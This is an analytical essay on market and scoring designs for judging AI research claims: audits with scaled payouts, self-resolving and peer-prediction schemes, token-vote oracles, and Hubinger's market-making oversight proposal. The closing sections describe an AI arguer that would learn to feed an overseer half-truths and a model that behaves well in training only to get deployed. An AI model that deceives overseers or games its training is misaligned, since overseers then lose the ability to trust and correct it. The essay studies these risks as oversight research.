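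With this rule, the sponsor in the earlier example can keep testing every claim priced at 0.80 or above if it also tests 1% of the others and multiplies gains and losses on those by 100. The trader who found the bug now earns $176 on average by moving the price to 0.10, compared with $56.7 for stopping at 0.81. However, she loses almost $22,000 if the claim is drawn for testing and passes. These sums grow without limit as the minimum chance of a test approaches zero. At a chance of 0.1%, the sponsor could lose up to $69,300 on one claim even with refunds. A minimum of a few percent therefore seems more practical than a tiny one.

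In the 2021 market on 41 experiments, the 24 findings with the highest and lowest prices were certain to be tested, so winning contracts on them paid one token each. Each of the other 17 had a 2/17 chance of being tested, and winning contracts on the two selected paid 17/2 = 8.5 tokens each. Contracts on the remaining 15 paid nothing. Traders risked only tokens the organisers had given them, which made the lottery easier to accept.

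The guarantee of honesty applies only to one trade at a time by someone who is indifferent to risk. Cautious traders will still prefer claims that are likely to be checked. The guarantee also assumes that traders don't care which option the decision maker picks, which is untrue of a laboratory that doesn't want its claim tested.

Traders can also guess which claims are likely to be checked, even when prices play no part in the choice. Liu and colleagues point out that traders may then concentrate on those claims and neglect the others. In Replication Markets, a point spent on a claim with a 6% chance of a replication was worth three times as much as one spent on an equally mispriced claim with a 2% chance. The organisers were concerned about this, so in the early rounds they asked forecasters whether each claim was more or less likely than average to be selected. They also planned to test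 whether traders held more contracts on the claims that replicators eventually chose. Replicators in SCORE could only attempt feasible studies, so an experienced psychologist could probably have guessed some of the choices.

### A price that applies only if someone tests the claim

When a sponsor cancels bets on untested claims, the price of a bet can differ from the chance that the claim would pass a test, because being chosen for testing may itself be evidence about whether the claim would pass.

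Suppose outsiders can test a claim about an AI model only if its developer gives them access, and half of all developers do. Claims by developers who give access hold up 80% of the time, and claims by those who refuse hold up 40% of the time. Before anyone knows whether a developer will give access, its claim has a 60% chance of being right. But a contract that pays $1 if the claim is right, and is void if the developer refuses access, is worth $0.80 because it settles only when the developer gives access. Traders are right to price it at $0.80, but a reader who takes that price as the chance that the claim is right will be 20 percentage points too confident.

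A true lottery avoids this because the draw doesn't depend on the quality of the claim. The lottery works only if the sponsor can test any claim it draws. A sensible rule would be to open a market only after the developer has deposited the code, data and model with the tester.

Even then, the price reflects the chance that a claim will pass the test, which differs from the chance that it is true. If a test passes 90% of true claims and 2.5% of false ones, and *t* is the chance that the claim is true, the contract is worth 0.90*t* + 0.025(1 − *t*). A price of 0.60 then implies a 66% chance that the claim is true, and a price of 0.90 implies certainty. Readers who know the test's error rates can make this correction, but those who take the raw price as the chance of truth will be too sceptical about good claims.

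### Waiting for the result

Scientific findings take a long time to check. The market on 41 experiments closed in November 2021, and the organisers paid traders only after finishing the last replication in October 2023. COVID-19 also delayed SCORE's replications.

Even a two-year delay distorts prices when traders have to pay for contracts in advance. At 5% interest, a trader who gives a claim a 98% chance of passing will pay at most $0.89 for a "yes" contract. She will buy a "no" contract only if the "yes" price is above $0.98, so she won't trade when the "yes" price is between $0.89 and $0.98. A company that needs a 90% chance before it relies on a monitoring program could see a price of $0.89 on a claim that every trader considers 98% certain.

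Paying interest on the stakes removes most of this distortion and costs the sponsor little, since the sponsor can invest the money while it waits. Interest doesn't help a trader who can earn more elsewhere. If she could earn 20% a year and the sponsor pays 5%, she will offer no more than $0.75 for the same contract.

Traders can also sell before the result. Someone who buys at 0.50 and sells at 0.75 a month later, after another laboratory has rerun the code, profits from being right early and can bet the money on another claim. This works well when new evidence keeps arriving. In Replication Markets, each round was open for about two weeks and little new evidence appeared, so trading for short-term profit mostly meant guessing what other traders would do. *Forecasting Newsletter* describes a trader called "unipedal", who started with a statistical model of replication but found that predicting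 price movements paid better than betting on his own estimates. He later automated his trades and wrote an account of making $10,000 from the project.

Unipedal objected that good traders could not use their winnings to gain influence over later prices, as they could in an ordinary market. Everyone began each round with the same 300 points (plus a bonus of up to 30% for taking part), and nobody learned any results until the end. Twardy similarly complained that the four earlier replication markets gave traders no feedback and so no chance to learn.

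Waiting also makes people lose interest. Liu and colleagues worried about this, so they paid monthly prizes for survey answers, using a scoring method that needs no replication results, and participation rose afterwards. A sponsor of markets on AI claims has an easier option when the claims are computational. It can draw a few claims every week, rerun them within days and pay at once, so traders learn from early results while later markets are still open.

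### How many audits an overseer needs

The market on 41 experiments shows how little a few checks can establish. Of the 12 highest-priced findings, 83% replicated, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 98%. Of the 12 lowest-priced findings, 33% replicated, with an interval of 10% to 65%, so the two intervals overlap.

To find out whether high prices are trustworthy, an overseer has to check enough claims with high prices. In the earlier case, a company would lose money if claims priced at 0.95 held up only 80% of the time. The overseer could check 40 of these claims at random and raise an alarm if five or more failed. The overseer would then raise an alarm about 5% of the time if the 0.95 prices were accurate, and 92% of the time if only 80% of the claims held up.

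A flat-rate audit may check too few high-priced claims to reach forty. If 500 of the 10,000 claims are priced between 0.90 and 1, a 2% audit will test only about ten of those 500. The overseer could instead test 8% of the high-priced claims (40 checks) and about 1.7% of the rest (160 checks). Payouts on the high-priced claims would then need a multiplier of 12.5, and payouts on the others a multiplier of about 59. The overseer should apply the same weights when estimating the success rate of the whole market, since each high-priced claim in the sample represents 12.5 claims and each of the others represents about 59.

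Measuring calibration across the full range of prices takes more checks. The overseer needs about 640 in total to estimate the success rate within ten percentage points in each of ten equal price bands. With 200 checks, four bands of 50 checks each are more realistic, with a margin of error of up to 14 points per band. The overseer can combine results from several months if the AI systems and the traders have not changed much over that time.

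Deterring overclaiming depends partly on the size of the penalty. If a laboratory gains $1,000 from each false claim that people accept, and the overseer checks 2% of claims with a test that catches 95% of false ones, the fine for a failed check must exceed $1,000/(0.02 × 0.95), or about $52,600. Honest laboratories would sometimes have to pay this fine too. One whose claims are right 90% of the time would pay about $100 per published claim on average, but it might have to pay $52,600 after one unlucky check.

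Penalties based on a run of failures are fairer, but they take time. Suppose a laboratory says that 90% of its claims are reliable when only 70% are, and the overseer penalises any laboratory with 11 or more failures in 50 checks. The overseer would mistakenly penalise an honest laboratory less than 1% of the time and would catch the overclaiming one 92% of the time. At a 2% check rate, however, 50 checks require 2,500 published claims. An AI system that produces 100 claims a week would take about six months to publish that many, and its developer may well have replaced it by then. More blatant exaggeration can be detected sooner. If only 30% of the claims hold up, ten checks will produce at least five failures 95% of the time, while an honest laboratory would do that badly about once in 600 times. Even ten checks require 500 claims at the 2% rate, so an overseer who suspects a new system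 should check its first few hundred claims at a much higher rate, then lower the rate once the system has a good record.

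## Paying bettors when no claim is checked

A random audit works only for claims that someone could test. Nobody can test a claim that a monitoring program prevented a disaster last year, because that would mean rerunning the year without the program. A claim about the effects of AI in 2060 can be tested, but not in time to pay traders now. For claims like these, researchers have designed self-resolving markets, which pay traders based on how their reports compare with other traders' reports, without checking the claim.

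### Paying at the closing price

The simplest version pays bettors according to the market's closing price. If the market closes at 0.80, every "yes" contract pays $0.80 and every "no" contract pays $0.20.

Suppose an LMSR market maker with *b* = 100 quotes a price of 0.50. A trader who moves the price to 0.80 just before the close gains $19.3 for certain, because the payout is the closing price, which her own trade sets. Moving it to either 0.99 or 0.01 would earn her $63.7. A trader who had earlier found a bug and moved the price from 0.50 to 0.20 would lose $90.2 if the market closed at 0.99.

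Keeping the closing time secret makes it harder to make the last trade, but any price that everyone expects is still self-fulfilling. If all the traders expect a close of 0.99, the contract is worth $0.99 to them whether or not the claim is true. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, compare this to the economist John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which people win by guessing what average opinion will be.

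Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams also offer a defence of self-resolving markets, which they call the "face value" hypothesis. Traders need something to coordinate on, and the question is the only thing they can all see, so each may bet as if it would really be settled and expect the others to do the same. They point out that stock prices respond to company profits even though no final event ever reveals what a share was worth. But a share entitles its owner to part of those profits, while the value of a contract in a self-resolving market depends entirely on other traders.

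*Self-resolving*, a guide for users of the betting site Manifold, advises against such markets for this reason, but suggests that anyone who runs one hide the closing time and include a random chance of settling the question properly. Even a small chance gives traders some incentive to move the price toward the claim's real chance of passing a check. Suppose that chance is 0.20, and the sponsor checks the claim 2% of the time and otherwise pays the closing price. If everyone expects a close of 0.99, a contract is worth 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.99, or $0.974, so an informed trader sells until the price is 0.974. If everyone expects that price, the contract is worth slightly less again. The expected price and the contract's value agree only at 0.20. The incentive is weak, however, because each step of this reasoning closes only 2% of the gap, so traders would have to think 34 steps ahead to close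 half of it.

### Peer prediction

Other designs drop the market and pay reviewers for individual reports. The obvious method is to pay two reviewers whenever their answers match, but this discourages them from reporting what only they know. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a labelling game in which one player recognises an Iberian lynx but writes only "lynx" because her partner probably won't know the species.

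*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a better method, peer prediction. Its numerical example concerns product reviews but fits research claims equally well. Suppose half of an AI system's claims are sound, and reviewers get a good impression of 85% of the sound claims and 45% of the unsound ones. A reviewer with a bad impression of a claim should still expect a 54% chance that the next reviewer has a good one. If the sponsor paid reviewers for matching answers, the first reviewer would say "good" despite her bad impression.

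Under peer prediction, the sponsor works out what her report implies about the next reviewer's report and scores that probability with the logarithmic rule. A report of "bad" implies a 54% chance that the next reviewer says "good", and a report of "good" implies a 71% chance. If the next reviewer is honest, her average scores are:

- for honestly saying "bad", 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69
- for falsely saying "good", 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75

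Honesty scores higher, and the sponsor can add a fixed fee so that nobody ends up owing money.

However, reviewers can score higher by all giving the same report regardless of the claim. If everyone says "good" about every claim, each reviewer scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. They also save themselves the work of reading the papers. No reviewer gains by switching to "bad" alone, since that would score ln 0.54, or −0.62.

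People do find such strategies. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, and were less honest than a control group on fixed pay. The comparison favoured fixed pay because honesty took no effort, since the workers only had to pass on a signal they had been given. Reviewing a paper takes hours of work, and fixed pay gives reviewers no incentive to do it.

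### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction also requires the sponsor to know the 50%, 85% and 45% in the example, which would be hard to estimate for a new AI system. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) avoids this by asking each person for their own answer and for the share of other people they expect to give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares.

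When a large number of the same reviewers judge an unsound claim, about 55% have a bad impression. Reviewers with a good impression predict that 29% will say "bad", those with a bad impression predict 46%, and the average prediction is 37.5%. "Bad" is therefore more common than predicted and scores ln(0.55/0.375) = 0.38, while "good" scores −0.30. A reviewer with a bad impression doesn't know whether the claim is sound, but averaged over both possibilities, she expects to score 0.15 for saying "bad" and −0.19 for saying "good". Honesty gives her the higher expected score even though she expects most of the others to disagree with her.

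A second score rewards accurate predictions of the other answers. If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone else will too, both scores are zero. Honest groups may earn no more than that, because when the sponsor weights the two scores equally, they always add up to zero across the whole group.

The method also assumes that everyone starts from the same probabilities, and the scores can be absurd when they don't. Lehmann cites a study of energy forecasts in which experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25%, or by 51% or more, got high scores, while those who chose the range in between got negative scores.

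Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this general kind and found the evidence for them sparse and weak. In most tests of the truth serum, researchers told people that honest answers would earn the most but didn't explain the scoring. People became more honest, but they might have done so under any formula.

### A market that stops at random

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, combine peer prediction with a market. It works as follows:

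1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports and then reports a probability once.
2. After each report, the market stops with a small fixed probability.
3. The last trader's report, *f*, takes the place of the outcome.
4. The last *k* traders receive a flat fee. Everyone else is paid according to how much closer her report was to *f* than the report before hers.

The measure of closeness is cross-entropy, which for a report *p* is −[*f* ln *p* + (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *p*)] and is smallest when *p* equals *f*. If the previous report was *p*₀, a trader receives

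*b* [*f* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *f*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀))].

This is the ordinary logarithmic rule with *f* in place of a 1 or a 0. An LMSR market maker could therefore run the market by paying *f* dollars for each "yes" contract, as in the closing-price design. Unlike in that design, the last trader can't profit from her own report, and she has seen everyone else's. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that a report from someone with that much information is a reasonable substitute for the truth.

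Their proof assumes that traders are rational, are indifferent to risk and share the same starting probabilities, and that all of them know this about one another. It also assumes that different evidence always leads to a different probability, so later traders can work out from a report what evidence the trader who made it saw. Every trader's evidence must be at least slightly informative, and there must be a limit to how conclusive it can be. The traders' errors must also be independent, meaning that once you know whether the claim is true, learning one trader's evidence doesn't help you predict another's. Traders can meet this last condition by running tests on separately collected data, but not if they share a faulty dataset.

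Under these assumptions, a trader who reports honestly expects the final forecast to equal her own on average. Later evidence will move it, but she can't predict the direction unless she lies, in which case later traders will believe her false report. Srinivasan and colleagues give an extreme case in which a trader believes the probability is 0.49 and her pay depends on the forecast of the next trader, who knows almost nothing. Reporting 0.99 instead of 0.49 raises her score from −0.693 to about −0.055.

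A milder example shows how more traders solve this. A claim is trading at 0.80, and each trader privately runs one test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. One trader's test supports the claim, so her honest report is 0.90. She could instead report 0.63, as if the test had gone against it. That is a bigger move, and it pays more if the final trader believes it. With *b* = 100, her average gains are:

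| Further independent tests reflected in the final report | Honest report (0.90) | False report (0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.94 | $7.58 |
| 1 | $3.94 | $4.11 |
| 2 | $3.94 | $1.47 |
| 5 | $3.94 | −$4.03 |

Later tests gradually outweigh her lie and bring the final forecast back towards the truth. The last *k* traders are paid a flat fee instead, because too few people report after them to correct a lie, and the very last trader would be scored against her own forecast. The flat fee gives them nothing to gain by lying, and since nobody knows when the market will stop, no trader knows in advance whether she will be one of them.

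If *k* is large enough, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and any lie would lower a trader's average pay. The required *k* depends partly on how much a trader's possible findings differ. A sponsor who doesn't know how much they differ can still get an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small chosen amount by lying.

Weak evidence makes *k* large. For tests that are right with probability *a*, the proof limits how far a lie can shift the final forecast that the liar expects, relative to her own belief, to

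¼ [*a*/(1 − *a*) − (1 − *a*)/*a*] × [2√(*a*(1 − *a*))]ᵏ.

Keeping this below one percentage point takes 11 later traders if their tests are right 90% of the time, 45 if they are right 70% of the time, and about 460 if they are right 55% of the time. The formula is cautious, as the table suggests, but a sponsor who wants the guarantee has to follow it. If *k* is 45 and a market has a 1-in-65 chance of stopping after each report, it will collect 65 reports on average, and each trader will have about a 50% chance of getting only the flat fee. For 10,000 claims, that is 650,000 reports. Replication Markets, by comparison, attracted fewer than six trades per claim in its first round.

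### What random stopping leaves open

Random stopping keeps traders from waiting until the last moment, and the flat fee removes the profit from reporting last, but neither deters someone who cares about the price itself. If a laboratory controls 10 of 100 traders and they arrive in random order, there is a 10% chance that one of the ten makes the final report and so determines what the others earn. This is still much better than the closing-price design, where a determined manipulator might set the payout almost every time, and manipulation gets more expensive as more honest traders join. False reports made earlier can also do damage, because honest traders who believe them will repeat the error in their own reports.

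The design also needs honest traders to begin with. Traders have a reason to be honest whatever the others do if the truth may come out one day, but if it never will, they profit from honesty only when they expect everyone else to be honest too. The proof shows that honesty is one stable pattern of behaviour, but there are others. For example, if all the traders repeat the opening price, nobody improves on anybody else and they all earn zero.

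Srinivasan and colleagues regard this pattern as unappealing because honest traders earn more than zero. That is true when evidence is free, and their paper leaves the cost of gathering evidence to future work. In the example above, an honest trader earns $3.94, so a trader whose test costs $5 does better by skipping the test and repeating the current price.

The sponsor could pay traders before the market stops by scoring each report against one made a fixed number of steps later. But if that number is even, traders can alternate between reports of 0 and 1. Each report then matches the one that determines its pay and is the opposite of the one before it, so the formula gives each trader an unlimited payment.

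The design seems best suited to questions on which evidence keeps accumulating without becoming decisive, such as whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. People know more about that question now than they did in early 2020, so paying the traders of 2020 according to later estimates would have rewarded good judgement. The design is much less useful for questions where later traders will know nothing new.

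### Experiments with people

In 2017, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams compared ordinary markets with self-resolving ones, which pay bettors according to the closing price. Six people took part in ten rounds, split at random each time into two markets of three, one of each kind. They bet on the share of black balls in an urn while receiving five random draws from it, and the markets closed at an unannounced moment. The average squared error was 0.012 in the self-resolving markets and 0.033 in the ordinary ones.

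Nearly all of that difference came from one round, in which the ordinary market closed at 72% when the true share was 28%. Without that round, the errors were 0.013 and 0.014. The experiment shows that people can take such a question at face value. One participant explained that the draws were all there was to go on. But the instructions described the closing price as the market's judgement in light of the draws, which may have encouraged this, and only four of the six clearly understood how the two payment rules differed. Nobody had a reason to manipulate the price, and Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams suggest that the slightest sign of manipulation might destroy the convention.

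A larger follow-up by Ahlstrom-Vij, *Self-resolving Information Markets*, found the two kinds of market almost equally accurate. But according to Lehmann, very few of the participants passed the comprehension check, so many may have traded the same way in both because they didn't realise the rules differed. *Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation* (Slamka, Jank and Skiera, 2012) tested three self-resolving rules on 78 people. All three did slightly worse than an ordinary market, but they were also no better than chance on yes-or-no questions, so there was probably little information for any market to collect.

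The psychology replication project by Forsell and colleagues became self-resolving by accident, because the replications took so long that the organisers paid traders at the final prices. Lehmann notes that no participant objected. The accuracy of those prices is not evidence for or against self-resolving markets, because people traded believing that real results would decide their pay.

Two other experiments are more encouraging about effort. Peker's *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* describes a market in which people buy or sell one unit of an asset whose value is the share of participants who answer "yes". In a test with boxes of marbles, participants could do extra work to draw a marble, which helped them judge which box was the right one. People in the market did more of this work than people on fixed pay, but less than people betting on the true answer. In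 the other experiment, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people make forecasts and told one group that their pay depended on matching a team of expert forecasters. This group was almost as accurate as people scored on actual outcomes. However, the experts were themselves scored on outcomes, so the group's pay still depended indirectly on the truth.

No experiment has yet tested people on anything like a research claim, where evidence is expensive to gather, traders can share a misconception, and somebody wants the price to be high.

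### Contracts that never expire

Klett (2026), in *A New Kind of Prediction Market for Science*, starts from broad questions that no single event will settle, such as whether language models can generalise beyond their training data. Klett would trade these ideas as perpetuals, meaning contracts that never expire, and connect them to ordinary markets on single experiments:

1. A scientist opens a market on the outcome of a planned experiment and states in advance which outcome would support the idea.
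2. Other people bet. The scientist runs the experiment and may trade on the result before publishing it, for a certain profit.
3. The scientist receives this profit as options on the idea. If the result supports the idea, these are calls, which are rights to buy the contract at a fixed price. Otherwise they are puts, which are rights to sell it.
4. The dealers who issue the options protect themselves by trading the idea contract in the same direction, buying after calls and selling after puts.

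A trader who expects future experiments to support the idea can therefore buy now and wait for the dealers' purchases to push the price up. Klett argues that this rewards careful work, since a scientist who publishes a fluke will hold options that lose value when later experiments contradict it.

The scheme is partly tied to the truth because the experiment markets settle on real results. But the idea contract never pays anything, so its owner can profit only by selling it. If a dealer issues calls and then buys 500 contracts, the purchase raises the price even if the experiment was weak. When the scientist cashes in the calls, somebody sells those contracts, and the price falls back unless other traders have changed their minds.

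The price can't be read as a probability either. If 60% of experiments support an idea and each brings in the same amount of money, every 100 experiments produce 60 rounds of buying and 40 of selling. Traders who foresee this will buy early, but nothing makes the price stop at 0.60. How high it should go depends on how much money scientists will have to spend.

Most importantly, traders are forecasting the experiments that people will actually run. Suppose every laboratory tests generalisation with the same benchmark, and its questions have leaked into the models' training data. The results will go on supporting the idea. A trader who knows about the leak will lose money by selling, unless she expects somebody to build a better test soon. The price is tied to expected demand, and through that to the truth only as far as future experiments are sound. (*Evidence Markets* describes a related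 scheme for comparing language models, in which traders submit the test questions that decide the winner and an AI judge screens them.)

### Errors that everyone shares

All these designs pay people for predicting what other informed people will say. They can penalise a reviewer who guesses or a trader who misreads her own test, because the others will probably disagree, but they can't penalise a mistake that everyone makes. If a dataset has reversed labels and 50 traders each run a different test on it, their tests will agree, the price will rise towards 1, and most of them will earn money. Copies of one language model could produce the same result even when the data has no faults, by all overlooking the same bug.

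A trader who notices such a mistake may even lose money. Suppose a claim is trading at 0.95 in the random-stopping market when she finds the reversed labels and reports 0.10. Later traders believe that everyone is running tests that are right 70% of the time, and one such test could lower the price only to 0.89. The proof by Srinivasan and colleagues allows traders to ignore any report that could not have come from the evidence they expect. If they ignore hers and the market ends at 0.95, she loses $199 with *b* at 100. Under a random audit with scaled payouts, the same report would earn her $238 on average.

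## Letting a judge's opinion decide the bets

When nobody can test a claim, a sponsor can still ask a judge to rule on it and pay out the bets according to the ruling. The verdict comes from outside the market, unlike in self-resolving markets, which only compare traders with one another. But traders then earn money by predicting the verdict, so the price is only as reliable a guide to whether the claim is true as the judge is.

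### Expert panels and later consensus

In Hanson's original 1990 scheme, a judging organisation agrees in advance to rule on a question by some date. It rules by giving each possible answer a percentage. If the judges rule 98% in favour of a claim, a $1 "yes" contract pays $0.98. If Wegener had bet on continental drift, an official body of geologists might have judged the bet a century later.

Percentage verdicts make prices harder to interpret. A price of 0.70 could mean that traders see a 70% chance of a firm "yes", or that they are sure the judges will split 70 to 30. An overseer would learn a lot by waiting for the verdict in the first case, but almost nothing in the second.

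Panels are also expensive. Three specialists who each spend five hours on a claim at $100 an hour cost $1,500, compared with $200 for the check in earlier examples, so a panel makes sense mainly for claims that no rerun can settle. Hanson would charge the fee to the bettors, which gives them a reason to sell before the judging date. If the stakes are too small to cover the fee, he would hold an "audit lottery". Suppose bettors have staked $10, the judge wants $5, and the fee may take at most 10% of the stakes. The organisers gamble the $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If they win, the judge gets $5 and the bettors divide $45. If they lose, every contract is worthless and the claim isn't judged. On average the bettors keep 90% of their money. The lottery is a random audit with scaled payouts, except that the bettors pay for it.

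To keep judges careful, Hanson would open a second market on whether a later, better-funded panel will reach the same verdict, and give the first panel part of its fee in contracts that pay out if it does. Judges would then expect to lose money by giving a verdict they thought would be reversed. Prices can also expose bias. If the same claim trades for months at 0.60 under one panel and 0.75 under another, traders evidently think at least one panel is biased. Hanson also lets judges call a question "too vague to judge", so people can place bets on the other answers that count only if a ruling is possible. Panels asked whether a model is "safe" might often choose that option.

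In *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson later proposed betting on what academics will agree on in a century or two, and cancelling the bets if they have reached no strong consensus by then. Sponsors would subsidise broad questions, and traders who keep the prices of broad and narrow questions consistent would move some of that money to particular experiments. Hanson expects some politics over who qualifies to judge the consensus, though less than in today's grant system.

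Waiting a century to judge AI claims would be no use, because the systems behind them will be long gone. A panel that judges them after two years might work, since by then other teams will have built on some results and quietly dropped others. The panel would still miss a false result that everyone kept using.

### Votes by token holders

Some betting platforms that run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls, leave the verdict to a crowd. *Augur* (2015) sets out one such system in detail. People who own a digital token called REP decide how questions turned out and earn a share of the platform's fees:

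1. A reporter named in advance states the outcome, with tokens at stake behind the answer.
2. Anyone who disagrees can stake tokens on another outcome. To succeed, challengers must raise its stake to twice the total on all the others.
3. The other side can challenge again, at a higher cost. If nobody does in the time allowed, usually a week, the outcome stands. Successful challengers on the winning side earn 40% on their tokens, paid from the losers' stakes.
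4. If a single challenge reaches 2.5% of all tokens, the token splits into a separate version for each outcome, and owners have 60 days to choose one.

The threat of a split is supposed to keep everyone honest, because nobody will want to bet on a platform that settles questions falsely, and the false version's tokens should therefore become worthless. On *Augur*'s assumptions, corrupting a verdict would cost an attacker more than they could gain as long as all the tokens together are worth at least three times the money at stake in the platform's markets.

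That argument works only if everyone can recognise the truth. *Augur* describes a 2006 bet on whether North Korea would fire a missile beyond its own airspace by the end of July. North Korea did so on 5 July, but the contract required confirmation by the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the betting site paid the people who had bet against a launch. If token owners had voted on this bet, some could have followed its purpose and others its wording, and both versions of the token might have kept some value. *Augur* says owners should declare ambiguous or subjective questions invalid, in which case every outcome pays the same.

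Polymarket uses a simpler system called UMA, and according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026) it still settles disputes by a vote of UMA's token holders. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that the proposal stands unless someone disputes it within a period of two hours to two days, and that people dispute only about 1.5% of proposals. If someone does dispute it, token holders cast hidden votes and reveal them later, and those who voted for the wrong outcome lose tokens.

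The best-known dispute was in a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would appear in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025, which had over $200 million in trades (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*). He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The BBC and other outlets called this a suit, and the market initially settled as "yes" before UMA's token holders disputed it and reversed the outcome, according to a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*. Traders complained that a few large holders had too much power, while UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied any manipulation. A similar dispute arose a year later in a larger market, over whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

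*SoK* (2025) points out that voters do best by agreeing with the majority. The truth is usually the obvious answer to agree on, but when it isn't, large holders can lead the vote. At the time, the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes, and the largest 13 had over 65%, enough to pass any verdict. Someone betting on a disputed question is therefore largely predicting the opinions of about a dozen wallet owners.

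Those owners may also have bets on the question. Suppose a large holder believes the right answer is "yes" but owns contracts that pay $100,000 if the verdict is "no". If ending up in the minority would cost her $5,000 in tokens, she can expect to profit from voting "no" whenever her vote raises the chance of that verdict by more than five percentage points. Even if no holder does this, losing bettors have good reason to suspect it. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation.

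Votes on research claims would probably be less reliable. Anyone can look at a photograph of a jacket, but judging a paper takes hours, and a voter earns just as much by guessing what the others will say. Busy voters can most easily agree on whatever the paper's abstract claims.

### Predicting what a human will end up believing

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a scheme called "AI safety via market making", in which the judge is a human overseer. It involves no money and no crowd. One AI model, here called the predictor, quotes the probability that the overseer will eventually accept a claim. A second, the arguer, tries to move that probability, as a trader would. Training on each question goes as follows:

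1. The predictor gives a probability.
2. The arguer writes whatever argument it expects to move that probability furthest, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and gives a new probability.
4. They repeat this until the probability stops moving.
5. The overseer reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.
6. Training rewards the predictor for having been close to the overseer's final figure at every step, and rewards the arguer for how far each argument moved the next prediction.

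After many questions, the developers discard the arguer and use the predictor alone.

The comparison with a market rests on how a trader could profit by changing a contract's value. If the price is $0.80 and she has an argument that would lower it to $0.20, she can buy "no" contracts at $0.20, publish the argument and sell them at $0.80. If the price doesn't move while traders are looking for such arguments, it must already reflect every argument they could make.

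Take the claim that a training method makes language models more honest, and a predictor that has not yet trained on similar claims. The exchange might go like this:

| Argument added | Predicted final belief |
|---|---|
| None (the predictor has seen only the paper) | 0.70 |
| The trained model answers "I'm not sure" far more often, and the test gives credit for that | 0.25 |
| On questions that both models answered, the trained model still made fewer false statements | 0.60 |
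| Four in ten of the test questions were in the training data | 0.10 |
| Nothing else moves the prediction | 0.10 |

The overseer reads the three arguments and also settles on 0.10. Training then pushes the predictor to anticipate such arguments and start near 0.10 on similar claims.

The arguer must optimize only for its next move. Raising the leaked questions first would move the prediction by 0.60, while the three arguments in the order shown move it by 0.45, 0.35 and 0.50, or 1.30 in total. An arguer that planned ahead would therefore learn to tell the overseer half-truths and correct them later.

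Hubinger compares the scheme with debate, an earlier proposal in which two models argue against each other before a human judge. On an open question, a debate covers only the two positions the debaters choose, while the arguer can raise anything that would change the overseer's mind. Hubinger also thinks it would be easier to verify that a model plans only one step ahead than that it plans only to the end of a debate. Such verification matters because a model with longer plans might behave well in training just to get deployed.

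Debate makes better use of the judge's time, however. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of 1,024 numbers. In a debate, one side states a total, the other points to the half that contains the error, then to the half of that half, and after ten steps the judge can check the disputed number directly. Market making in its basic form would take about 1,000 additions. Hubinger proposes letting the arguer cite the predictor's own totals for the two halves, so that the judge adds just once. But then the judge relies on figures that no human has checked, and mistakes from early in training could support each other.

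The more basic objection is that the prediction converges on whatever persuades the overseer. Suppose the point about leaked questions is wrong because the questions only look alike, but it takes a statistician to see this. An overseer without that training will still end at 0.10, and the predictor will be rewarded for predicting that. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments may persuade people even after they have heard every reply. He would let the arguer cross-examine the earlier copy of itself that made an argument, which should expose deliberate lies but not honest mistakes that both copies make. Some questions also take people far too long to think through. An educated person asked in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea would have needed arguments that took centuries to develop.

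The process may never settle down. Once the predictor anticipates every argument, the arguer earns nothing. It may then do better by choosing its arguments at random, so that the predictor can't tell which ones the overseer will read.

### What researchers have built since

In an early student project, *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024), Holmes showed that freely available language models could play both roles, but did not implement the training.

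Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a much larger test, again without training. Two copies of the same model acted as predictor and arguer, and the predictor estimated the answer to a question rather than a human's opinion of it. The two copies stopped after ten predictions, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of one another. The team tested 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families on five sets of questions about common misconceptions, everyday moral dilemmas, common sense and fairness.

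The gain is the accuracy of the last prediction minus that of the first. It averaged 6 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen models, depending on the question set, and −1 to 5 points for the other two families. Individual results ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 20.1, and accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Mid-sized models tended to gain most, probably because the smallest could not use the arguments well and the largest had less room to improve.

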